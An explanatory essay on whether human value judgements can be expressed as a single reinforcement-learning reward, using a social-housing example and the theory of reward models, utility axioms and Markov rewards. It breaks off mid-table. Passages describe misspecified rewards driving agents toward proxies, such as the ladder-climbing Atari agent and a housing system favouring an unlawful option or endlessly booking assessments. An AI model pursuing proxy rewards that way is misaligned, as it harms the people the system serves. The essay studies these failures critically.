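# Can human value judgements be expressed as a single reward number?

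## How human judgements become part of a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries things out, receives a number called the reward after each attempt, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Engineers have used it to play board games, control robots and fusion reactors, and shape how language models answer people. Designers use the reward to specify what they want, which is easy in a board game, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. It is harder for a system that screens job applicants or allocates scarce housing, because its owners want it to be fair and lawful as well as efficient, and training still uses a single number. A common solution is to score each of these considerations, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Anyone who combines judgements this way assumes, for instance, that any two outcomes can be ranked and that extra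 efficiency can make up for a lack of fairness. Economists and philosophers were debating such assumptions long before anyone trained a machine on them.

### States, actions and returns

The standard account of the method is in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the 2018 textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. They divide a learning problem into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward. States and actions can have as much structure as the designer likes, but rewards "are always single numbers". In the chapter's example of a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes useful chemicals, the state is a list of sensor readings and ingredients, and the action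 is a target temperature and a stirring rate.

A policy is a rule that says what the agent does, or with what probability, in each state. The measure of a policy is its return, which in the simplest case is the sum of all the rewards it collects. One of the textbook's robots gathers empty drink cans in an office. It gets 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Suppose a bold policy collects seven cans in a morning but needs two rescues, while a cautious one collects four cans and needs none. The returns are 1 and 4, so the cautious policy is better by this measure. Cans and rescues are very different things, but whoever chose these rewards had already decided that three cans make up for one rescue.

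Some tasks have no natural end, and there the plain sum could grow without limit. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes next and as 7.29 if it comes three steps after that. The textbook also assumes that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. A reward that depends only on the current state and action is called a Markov reward.

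The reward is a single number because training has to rank policies. Chance affects what happens, so a policy has many possible returns, and training compares policies by the average, called the expected return. Learning consists of changing the policy and keeping the changes that raise this average. This requires a way to rank any two policies, which single numbers always provide, because either two numbers are equal or one is larger. Suppose the designer of the can-collecting robot reported cans and rescues separately. The bold policy would do better on cans and worse on rescues, and training could not proceed until somebody decided how many cans a rescue is worth or set some other rule for ranking the pairs.

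Sutton's reward hypothesis, which he put forward in 2004, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a scalar signal, meaning a single number. The textbook defends it mostly by pointing to past successes. Researchers have taught robots to walk by rewarding forward motion, and to leave mazes by subtracting 1 for every step they spend inside. Anyone can measure the results of these tasks, so they are weak evidence about fairness. The chapter also includes an exercise asking readers for clear exceptions to the wider framework. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate argue that tasks with several objectives are an exception to the hypothesis, while Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what conditions a set of preferences must meet for it to hold.

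However widely the hypothesis applies, writing the reward is difficult. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one that is also rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. Who won a chess game is at least a matter of fact, but no instrument can measure whether an allocation of flats was fair, so that part of the reward has to come from somebody's judgement.

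The machine-learning researcher Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that "value" means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral principle in ethics, and that papers often use both senses without distinguishing them. A value judgement is a judgement in the moral sense, such as that an outcome is good or unfair, or that an act is forbidden.

### Ratings, comparisons and rubrics

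The simplest way to turn a human judgement into a number is to ask a rater to score a piece of behaviour, perhaps from 1 to 5. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) describes a method that smooths the raters' separate scores into continuous values, treats these as the correct rewards, and trains a model to predict them. A model that learns from a sample of human judgements to score behaviour nobody has looked at is called a reward model. During training, the agent mostly receives the model's predictions and rarely, if ever, a person's own score.

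Designing a rating scale also involves value judgements. In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) grade the safety of answers from models that handle both images and text on a seven-point scale, from −3 for the most harmful to +3 for the safest. A bare refusal of a dangerous request gets 0 or 1, and an answer must add a warning or some guidance to get 2 or 3. The scale therefore builds in the judgement that a refusal with advice is safer than a refusal alone. The researchers cite earlier findings that OpenAI's GPT-4o matches human annotators, which suggests that a model supplied some of the labels. They also collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety, arguing that a single ranking serves both badly because a system that refuses everything is safe but useless. In training, they treat safety as a limit the system must respect, rather than adding it to helpfulness in a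 weighted sum.

Most training on human judgement uses comparisons. According to Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone in the field trains on choices between two answers and keeps ratings on the side. People can often tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either. But a choice is not yet a reward, and the usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every option has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater picking A over B depends on the two scores in this way:

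P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here exp(r) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance that a rater picks A. The chance rises to about 73 per cent if A's score is higher by 1, and to about 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the chances. Training starts with the raters' recorded choices and searches for the scores that make those choices most probable. If raters disagree over a pair, their disagreement appears only as a narrower gap between the two scores. A reward model learns to produce such scores for new answers, and its output becomes the reward. According to Lambert, that one number combines helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, and also reflects the annotators' culture and the layout of the screen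 they worked on.

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, apply the method to an explicitly moral question. Their system takes over a self-driving car when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and chooses between holding course, swerving left and swerving right. Two raters, both recruited from a college population, compared pairs of manoeuvres and said which was "more ethically appropriate", and a Bradley-Terry reward model learned from their choices. The final reward gives this learned score a weight of 0.7 and a set of basic safety terms a weight of 0.3, with an optional further term for written moral rules. In 17 of 40 test scenarios, the system made the same choice as a rulebook that always minimises casualties. The team attributes the disagreement in the other scenarios to the raters, who tended to favour self-sacrifice over redirecting harm onto others.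 It says the preferences it found are those of the two raters only.

A rubric breaks the judgement into items before anyone gives a grade. Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, writes one for a system that answers questions about financial regulation. Its 16 principles are based on the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and include fair treatment of clients and candour about uncertainty. A second language model grades each answer against a sample of the principles, giving 1.0 for Yes, 0.6 for Partial and 0.3 for No. Sarkar adds a separately weighted average of checks that mostly need no judge, such as whether the provisions cited in the answer exist and whether the system handed the question to a human when it should have. A breach of the system's guardrails subtracts a fixed penalty. The total is used to rank the system's attempts, and the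 ranked pairs serve as training data, so the rubric scores are turned back into comparisons. The pilots provide little evidence that the design works. In two nominally identical runs on the same eight test tasks, before this training, the system caught all of the questions meant for a human in one run and half of them in the other.

The weights in a rubric are sometimes chosen to make training work, even though they look like statements of importance. *Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation* (Jain, Singhvi and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small language model to accept or reject résumés. The reward gives a weight of 0.40 to the decision and 0.20 each to the plausibility of the model's score, the match of skills and the reading of the applicant's experience. Within the decision item, the model loses 2 points for rejecting a suitable candidate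 and 1 for accepting an unsuitable one, which reflects a view about which mistake is worse. But Jain and colleagues arrived at the weights and score ranges by trial and error. Harsher penalties had made the model reject too readily, and they kept the configuration that trained most stably. They also generated the résumés from templates and rules, so the reward is not based on any recruiter's verdict on a real applicant.

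### The weighted sum

Designers in unrelated fields use much the same formula, a weighted sum of scores. *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (2025) assigns factory workers to tasks and merges four scores into "a single scalar signal": the worker's preference, physical suitability and experience, plus the fairness of the schedule. The designers score fairness only once the whole schedule is complete but score the other three at every assignment, so they multiply the fairness weight by the number of assignments to keep the others from outweighing it. In *OccuReward* (2026), which covers heating and power control in buildings, a language model writes the weighted sum and revises it after feedback on how evenly comfort is distributed among the occupants. Over three rounds, the comfort score of the worst-served occupant, an elderly woman, rose from 0.12 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1.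 The revision raised the weights on solar power and battery use, and according to the paper, the energy saved that way made warmer rooms possible.

With the particulars stripped out, the pattern is this:

R = w₁·task + w₂·equity + w₃·ethics + w₄·compliance

This formula is a schematic form of what many designs have in common, not a particular proposal. The task score measures how well the system does its job in the narrow sense. The other three scores represent fairness between people, moral acceptability more broadly, and compliance with law and regulation. Each might come from ratings, a Bradley-Terry model or a rubric. The designer chooses fixed weights, w₁ to w₄, usually so that they add up to 1.

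A city might use such a reward to train a system for allocating social housing. Scores run from 0 to 10, and the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, as in the résumé screener. For simplicity, each allocation is a one-step decision, so its reward equals its return. The system can choose option A, which does the job very well but breaks one of the city's legal duties, or option B, which is lawful but does the job only moderately well.

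| Consideration | Weight | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.4 | 9 | 5 |
| Equity | 0.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Ethics | 0.2 | 7 | 7 |
| Compliance | 0.2 | 2 | 9 |
| Weighted total | | 6.6 | 6.4 |

Option A's total is 3.6 + 1.2 + 1.4 + 0.4 = 6.6, and option B's is 2.0 + 1.2 + 1.4 + 1.8 = 6.4. A's reward is 0.2 higher, so training on this reward pushes the system towards A, the unlawful option.

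## What a value judgement says, and what preserving it would mean

In the housing example, somebody had to judge both options to give each a 6 for equity. Suppose the city employs an equality officer to do this. She concludes that another allocation "is unfair to disabled applicants" and gives it 3 out of 10. Her statement and her score come from the same judgement, but only the score goes into the reward.

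### The parts of a judgement

The officer's judgement has a direction and a strength. It counts against the allocation, and she thinks the unfairness is serious but has seen worse. A score of 3 records both, as long as everyone knows where on the scale unfairness begins.

The judgement also belongs to a category. By "unfair" she might mean that the allocation is bad and a fairer one would be better, or that the city must not go ahead with it. Her grounds are the facts that make the allocation unfair in her eyes. Her judgement holds only under certain conditions, and she might withdraw it if she learned that no step-free flat was vacant that month. It also has an authority that a passer-by's judgement would not have, because the city appointed her to make such judgements and may have to act on them. The number 3 does not include the judgement's category, grounds, conditions or authority.

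The grounds matter most when somebody tries to correct the unfairness. Two districts' allocations might both get a 3 for different reasons. In the first, the system gave the step-free flats to people who can climb stairs, while wheelchair users stayed on the waiting list. In the second, the flats went to suitable people, but many blind people never got onto the list because the online application form didn't work with screen readers. The first district needs to match flats to people's needs, but the second needs a new form, because better matching won't help people who aren't on the list. Training on these two scores discourages both allocations equally.

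### Good and bad, right and wrong

Philosophers distinguish evaluative judgements, about what is good, bad, better or worse, from deontic judgements, about what is required, permitted or forbidden. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask which kind a reward could express. They also consider judgements about whether a response is fitting, meaning that it gets the situation right. Giving money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is fitting, but giving the same sum because most doctors have brown eyes is not. The fourth kind they consider identifies a fact as a reason for or against doing something.

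For the difference between evaluative and deontic judgements, they draw on five contrasts from Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*.

| | Good and bad | Required, permitted and forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees | Yes: one option can be better than another | No: no act is "more required" than another |
| Neutral middle | Yes | No |
| Opposites | Bad is the reverse of good, and some things are neither | Forbidden is simply the absence of permitted |
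| Definable through each other | No | Yes: an act is required if leaving it undone is not permitted |
| Depends on the alternatives | No | Yes |

The last row of Knoks and Slavkovik's own table is reversed, so goodness depends on the alternatives and rightness does not. Berker's version is more plausible, because a damp flat is equally bad for a family whatever other flats are vacant, but whether the city may offer it depends on whether a dry one is available.

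Berker also mentions a widely cited psychology study in which people rated actions from 1 to 7, with 1 labelled forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. He asks what a 3 could mean, and whether it would be "a little bit forbidden".

Knoks and Slavkovik apply the same thought to rewards. They conclude that a reward cannot be read as a deontic verdict, because a reward comes in degrees and a deontic status does not. A reward might instead be a reason, counting for an action if it is positive and against it if it is negative, but they see two problems with this. The first is that there are usually several reasons for and against an action, while the reward is one number. This matters less when one action can lead by chance to several rewards, and it is no longer a problem if the rewards are reasons for a whole policy, which collects many of them. The second, more serious problem is that reasons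 come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, so they ought to be more than numbers to be added up.

The remaining possibility is that a reward measures how good an action is. But actions are usually good in one respect and bad in another. In Knoks and Slavkovik's example, smoking a cigarette gives pleasure now but damages health, while going for a run does the opposite. A single reward can represent only one of these respects. A vector reward, which has a separate number for each value, does better. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer such designs, but they object to those that rank the values in the same order in every situation.

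Some philosophers would reject the first step of the argument. *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way* (Sinhababu, 2018) claims that rightness and wrongness vary on a continuous scale. *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* (Hurka, 2019) grants that an act is either wrong or not, but points out that murder is more seriously wrong than stealing a car. Hurka compares this to being over six feet tall, which is a yes-or-no matter defined by a cutoff on a scale, even though some people are further over the cutoff than others. Perhaps a designer could treat a reward the same way and declare every total below some cutoff forbidden.

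This shows that a number together with a cutoff can express a prohibition. But a cutoff on the weighted sum doesn't help in the housing example. The unlawful option A had a higher total than the lawful option B, so any cutoff that rules out A also rules out B. The cutoff would have to apply to the compliance score before it goes into the sum.

Hurka's discussion raises a further difficulty for sums, which keep only the gap between the strength of the duty an act breaks and the strength of the duty it fulfils. Suppose one act breaks a duty of strength 10 and fulfils one of strength 6, while another breaks a duty of strength 6 and fulfils one of strength 1. The first is more seriously wrong if only the broken duty counts, but the second is if the gap counts, because its gap is 5 and the first's is 4. Hurka thinks the gap is the right measure for duties to do good, because someone who saves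 six people when they should have saved ten has done less wrong than someone who saves none. He doubts that it is right for killing, because a doctor who murders one person and uses the organs to save five does not seem much less guilty for having saved them.

Knoks and Slavkovik themselves suggest a different reply, that an action counts as right if it is part of the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return. One advantage of this view is that rightness has no degrees, since an action either belongs to that policy or does not. Rightness also depends on the alternatives, as Berker says it should, and an action with a bad immediate reward can be right if it is part of the best overall course.

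But the optimal policy in the housing example chooses option A, the unlawful allocation, which would therefore count as right. The policy can establish only what is right according to the reward. It also treats everything short of the best as wrong, so a lawful allocation that falls slightly short would have the same status as a flagrantly illegal one. Berker argues that even if the required act were always the best one, being required would still not be a way of being best. Someone who thinks we must do whatever has the best results thinks the act is required because it is best, which connects two different things. An optimal policy could match the officer's verdicts in every case without recording any such connection. Whether that would be good enough depends on how much of her judgement the city wants to keep.

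### Four standards of preservation

Suppose the officer has scored three policies for handing out flats, and her scores accurately reflect how strongly she prefers one to another. Designers propose three rewards, X, Y and Z, which give the policies the following expected returns.

| Policy | Officer | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match flats to needs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 21 |
| Oldest application first | 8 | 2 | 3 | 17 |
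| Fastest reply to an advert | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The weakest standard is that the reward should have the same best policy as the judgement. All three rewards meet it, and so would many others. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a known obstacle to working out people's values from their behaviour, because many reward functions explain the same conduct. A reward can meet the standard while measuring something different from the original. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes one that scores each action by how far it falls short of the best action available at that moment. The best action always gets 0 and worse ones get less, so the best policy stays the same. The paper also reports an experiment by Knox and colleagues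 in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated this one.

The next standard is that a reward must rank all policies in the same order as the officer does. X fails because, if the city lacks the data to match flats to needs, it favours the fastest reply, which the officer thinks worst. The same thing could happen if training doesn't find the best policy.

Y ranks the policies correctly but fails the third standard, which requires the same strengths of preference. This matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose new software is equally likely to make full matching possible or to break down and leave the city with the fastest-reply rule. On the officer's numbers, this gamble is worth 6 on average, less than the 8 for taking the oldest application first. On Y's numbers, the gamble is still worth 6 but the oldest-first rule is worth only 3, so Y wrongly ranks the gamble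 higher. Z ranks them correctly because its numbers are the officer's multiplied by 2, plus 1, which keeps the relative sizes of the gaps the same. If the ranking also covers every gamble between policies, the second and third standards are equivalent, because two sets of numbers rank all gambles alike only if one set can be turned into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

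The strongest standard also requires the same grounds, so that verdicts change correctly when circumstances change. If the first of the two districts that scored 3 installs lifts in every building, stairs no longer shut anyone out, and the officer might raise its score to 8. Lifts in the second district would not change the form, so its score should stay at 3.

A scalar reward can behave like this because it is computed from the state, which can include lifts and forms. The hard part is finding the right function. Suppose every badly scored district in the records has both inaccessible flats and an unusable form. A function that penalises only the inaccessible flats and one that penalises only the form would then fit every score equally well, and their outputs would differ only after somebody installed the lifts. More scores from similar districts would not show which function is right, but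 asking the officer for her reasons might.

### Means and ends

Scores and choices often don't show whether someone values a thing for itself or for what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

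Reinforcement learning uses "reward" for how desirable a state is in itself and "value" for the future reward expected from it. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers sometimes also use "reward" for a state's usefulness as a step towards something else.

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state environment to show how much damage this can do. In the ordinary state, the agent receives a reward of 0 per step and has a small chance at each step of reaching a stepping stone, which gives a reward of −1. From the stepping stone, it can either stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the ordinary state.

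Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the chance of reaching the stepping stone is 1 in 100 per step. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the stepping stone is mistakenly given a reward of 5 because it leads to the goal, a round trip earns 105 under this reward, or about 1.03 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 5 per step. An agent trained on this reward stays there for good and, by the true reward, loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result.

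Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment any fixed degree of mixing, even a slight one, has the same effect once the goal is rewarding enough and hard enough to reach. They also show how the mistake can arise from the usual way of learning rewards from comparisons. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in the two clips of behaviour they see. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, the method, given unlimited comparisons of single steps, learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward.

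The proofs cover only the three-state environment. The paper predicts similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely revisit the goal but can stay at an unrewarding step towards it, and leaves a general theorem to later work. It cites an example from an earlier Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to fetching a key, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

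The housing system could go wrong in a similar way. If officers favour case histories in which the system books an accessibility assessment, because assessments usually lead to suitable flats, a learned reward might assign value to the assessment itself. The system could then earn more reward by booking assessments repeatedly than by housing anyone. The learned reward leaves out a ground for the officers' judgement, and it fails even the weakest standard because it changes which policy is best.

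Rewarding steps along the way can be harmless. A method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999 adds reward when the agent moves to a more promising state and subtracts it when the agent moves to a less promising one. Staying put earns nothing extra. Over a whole run, the additions and subtractions cancel except for an amount fixed by the starting point, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But a designer can use this method only after deciding which rewards belong to the goal itself.

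### Thick concepts

The officer could have called the allocation discriminatory, which would have condemned it and roughly described what was wrong with it. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called concepts of this kind thick. Brutality and courage are thick because people must consider the facts to apply them, and usually condemn or praise something by doing so. "Bad" and "better" are thin because they express an evaluation but describe almost nothing about the thing evaluated.

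Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the preferences used in AI training, and the utility functions that represent them, are thin in this sense. A record that someone prefers one option to another doesn't include their reasons, so it is a poor guide to how they would judge an option they haven't seen. Adding "helpful" to the list of features that a reward takes into account isn't enough either, because judging whether an act was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act contributed to it.

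Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options under separate concepts, then compare the results where the context allows, and finally decide. In the second stage, some pairs of options may remain unranked, and the reasons for trade-offs can be recorded. The model is meant to describe how people decide, not to serve as a design for a machine. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have built a system that divides the task in a similar way. It learns what each value means in a particular setting separately from how much weight each person gives it, and they test it on simulated firefighting and route planning. This preserves more of the grounds for a judgement than a single rating does, but the system still combines the results into a weighted sum at the end.

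In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79 per cent never define values and 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in. They classed 66 per cent of the papers' accounts of values as thin and 3 per cent as thick, but these two figures are uncertain because the annotators agreed on that question only 52.8 per cent of the time. The sample also came from papers that cite four influential works, most of them about training on human preferences, so it was likely to include many preference-based papers.

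*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that replacing the number with a plain-text statement of values would not be enough. For example, an instruction to be "helpful" does not specify whether a system should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the underlying ideas. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would record how values support one another. Such a model might record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible, or values health in order to be there for their children.

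Such a model has to restrict what counts as a value. It might exclude anything a person wants only as a means, such as wealth, or require that people could justify a norm to one another. It might also require a new value to improve on an old one, as when respect for the other person explains when honesty should come before tact. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when wording the reply, and records answers such as whether the reply is kind or supportive, but not the slogans of either side. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

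### Whether right conduct is enough

A defender of scalar reward could accept all of this and reply that it doesn't matter, because a reward only has to produce the same best policy. The can-collecting robot's −3 for a flat battery does not have to mean anything, provided the robot stops running its battery flat. Likewise, if training on some number produces the fair allocations the city wants, nobody needs to read that number as a verdict or a reason. The designers of the résumé screener took this view when they kept the weights that trained best.

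The reply answers the argument about categories well. A reward that comes in degrees can still produce conduct that never breaks an absolute rule, and testing can show whether it does.

This defence is less convincing about grounds, because right conduct has to include conduct in situations that nobody scored. Knoks and Slavkovik use the example of someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child. Saving the child was right, but the promise was still a reason to go to the dinner, and it helps to explain why the rescuer feels the need to apologise. Apologising is conduct too, so the designer should reward it, but would think to do so only by knowing that the promise had been a reason. The reward may not need to contain the grounds, but somebody has to know them to write the reward and to recognise when the resulting conduct is wrong.

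Knoks and Slavkovik also object that a system of this kind can justify its decisions only by the uninformative fact that they maximised the reward. A disabled applicant who has been refused a flat could reasonably expect more. The city might keep its reasons in a separate document and show her that, but the document would justify the refusal only if the system decides in line with it. To check this, the city would have to test the system on cases where the reasons and the past scores support different decisions.

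How well the reply works also depends on what moral judgements are. Realists hold that they describe moral facts, which don't depend on what anyone thinks. This suits the defender quite well, because a reward could lead to the right acts without resembling a moral judgement, much as a column of mercury can show the temperature without resembling heat. But for a realist, a reward that agrees with every rater can still be wrong, because all the raters may be mistaken.

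Expressivists hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. A number might record how strong the disapproval is, but people also use moral words without expressing the attitude. The officer can say "if this allocation is unfair, the city must redo it" before she has decided whether it is unfair. If she later decides that it is, she can conclude that the city must redo it. Explaining this reasoning is a well-known difficulty for expressivists, called the Frege–Geach problem. A score of 3 does not help, because no score represents unfairness that she is only supposing.

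The reply is weakest against constructivism, the view that a moral judgement is correct if it would result from a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement. In one version, a principle is correct if nobody could reasonably reject it. Reasons are then part of what makes an allocation fair, and a system that reaches the same allocation in a different way has at best matched the result. A constructivist could still accept a scalar reward if the people affected had debated how the city should set it and could challenge it later. To do so, they would need to know what the scores stood for, which they could not learn from a list of numbers and weights alone.

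## When a ranking can be written as one number

The equality officer's scores of 10, 8 and 2 ranked three housing policies and determined which gambles between them were worth taking. Most moral judgements don't come with such numbers, so somebody has to supply them. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started with preferences alone and identified four conditions, called axioms, that the preferences must meet before numbers can represent them.

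### Four axioms and a theorem

Policies have uncertain results, so the preferences have to cover gambles as well as certain outcomes. Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, either one is better or the two are equally good. If one allocation houses a refugee family and another houses a man leaving hospital, the officer cannot answer that the two don't compare. Bowling and colleagues distinguish incomparability from indifference. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana has ranked them as equal, but someone who finds justice and mercy incomparable has not ranked them at all.

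Transitivity rules out circular rankings. If the officer ranks housing the family above housing the man, and the man above a nurse who works nearby, she must rank the family above the nurse. She might break this rule by judging one pair on urgency and another on time spent waiting.

Independence requires that a possibility shared by two gambles not affect which one is preferred. Suppose the officer would rather house the family than the man, but the flat has a 50 per cent chance of failing its safety inspection, in which case nobody moves in. She must still prefer to offer it to the family, whatever the chance of failure, because a failed inspection has the same result under both offers.

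Suppose an officer ranks a well-matched allocation above an adequate one, and the adequate one above an allocation in which a faulty boiler kills a tenant. The continuity axiom then requires that there be some probability of the death, perhaps one in a hundred million, at which she considers a gamble between the best and worst outcomes just as good as the adequate allocation for certain. If she would accept no added risk of death for better matching, she violates the axiom.

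Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four axioms if and only if a utility function can represent them. Such a function gives preferred options higher numbers and values each gamble at the average of its possible outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The preferences determine these numbers, except that we can multiply them all by a positive number or add the same constant to each, as with reward Z in the previous section.

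The break-even points are enough to find the numbers. We can assign a utility of 10 to matching flats to needs and 2 to the fastest-reply rule. If the officer thinks taking the oldest application first is just as good as a 75 per cent chance of matching flats to needs and a 25 per cent chance of the fastest-reply rule, its utility is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. The 8 summarises which gambles she would accept, so a colleague who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would get the same number if he had the same break-even point.

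People often make choices that break these axioms, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in many experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from behaving consistently in pursuit of it, and that their results concern goals people can express rationally. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it helps designers of reward models less, because they usually have only raters' actual choices to learn from.

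Some carefully considered goals also break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues show this for goals that maximise one average while setting a limit on another. In the housing example, option A scored 9 for task and 2 for compliance, and option B scored 5 and 9. Suppose the city wants the highest average task score among policies whose average compliance is at least 5. It prefers B to A because A is below the limit. But it prefers a coin toss between A and B to B for certain, because the coin toss has an average compliance of 5.5 and an average task score of 7. This violates the independence axiom, under which replacing half of B's probability with something worse than B should not be an improvement.

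The same rule also violates continuity. If a new option C scores 7 for task and exactly 5 for compliance, the city ranks C above B and B above A. Mixing even a tiny chance of A into C brings average compliance below 5 and makes the gamble worse than B, so no gamble between C and A is exactly as good as B. A defender of the axioms could say that the limit was badly chosen, since it lets the city act unlawfully half the time. A limit on each allocation would avoid the coin toss, but a city that refused any chance of a breach would still violate continuity.

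### From whole histories to single steps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers apply to whole courses of events, whereas a learning system receives a reward at every step. The simplest way to bridge the gap is to pay the system the change in utility that each step brings:

reward for a step = u(history including the step) − u(history before it)

When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. The four axioms therefore guarantee that some reward exists. But calculating it may require a complete record of the past, and Bowling and colleagues note that a system or observer with limited memory may be unable to calculate it.

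A Markov reward depends only on the present step, and it requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Take any step t and any two ways, A and B, in which events might continue. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on t but not on A or B. Putting the same step in front of two continuations may shrink the difference between them, but always by the same factor. If γ is 1, somebody facing an equal chance of A and B would not mind which of them had the extra step put in front of it.

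Their Markov reward theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are rewards r and discounts γ for which

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and every continuation h. Applying this formula repeatedly gives a discounted sum of rewards, like the return in the first section, except that the discount can vary from step to step. The discount is therefore part of what the preferences express, though designers often treat it as a technical setting.

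The fifth axiom has moral consequences because γ is never negative. An earlier event can shrink or remove the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse it, as a promise can. The officer might rank giving a flat to the Khan family above giving it to the Lowe family, whose need is slightly less urgent. But if the city promised the flat to the Lowes yesterday, she might rank giving it to them higher. Her preferences can satisfy the first four axioms, but no Markov reward represents them unless the present state records the promise.

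### The best policy and the whole ranking

These theorems concern whole rankings. The weakest standard in the previous section, which requires only that the right policy rank first, is much easier to meet. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers policies that choose by the present state alone (stationary) and never at random (deterministic). Such a policy is optimal if the reward is 0 for the action it would take in each state and −1 for every other action. Every stationary, deterministic policy, including any unethical one, is therefore optimal under some Markov reward.

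The recipe requires somebody to know the right action in every state, and it ranks the remaining policies crudely, because every mistake gets the same penalty. Suppose one policy makes a single mistake, sending a wheelchair user to a fourth-floor flat without a lift. Another makes two mistakes, each time choosing the second-best of two nearly identical flats. Without discounting, their returns are −1 and −2, so the policy with the serious mistake ranks higher.

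This matters whenever training doesn't reach the optimal policy, which Skalse and Abate consider common in complicated environments such as those in robotics. They therefore judge a reward by its full ranking. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) does the same. The designer could increase the penalty for the fourth-floor flat, but to choose the size of every penalty, they would have to work out the ranking.

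Even the easy standard excludes policies that must act at random. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which no Markov reward can make the only optimal policy. Nor can one do so for drawing lots for a flat between two applicants with equal claims. The lottery's expected return is the average of the returns from giving the flat to each applicant. An average can't be higher than both, so if the lottery is optimal, always favouring the same applicant is optimal too.

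### Treating like cases alike

A reward can also fail to express rankings that involve no chance. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward ranks them above all other policies. In one of their examples, the system has the same two actions available in each of two states and must choose a different action in each. The opposite requirement, choosing the same action in both states, corresponds to the principle of justice that like cases should be treated alike.

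Suppose two applicants for the city's priority list are alike in every relevant way. The system sees the first applicant's file and admits or refuses them, then does the same for the second. Its first decision doesn't affect which file it sees next. The officer has no view on whether the list should be generous or strict, but thinks the two must receive the same answer. She therefore ranks admitting both and refusing both above admitting only one.

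A Markov reward assigns a number to each decision on each file. The rewards for admitting the first and second applicants are a₁ and a₂, and the rewards for refusing them are r₁ and r₂. These are the amounts after any discounting.

| Policy | First applicant | Second applicant | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
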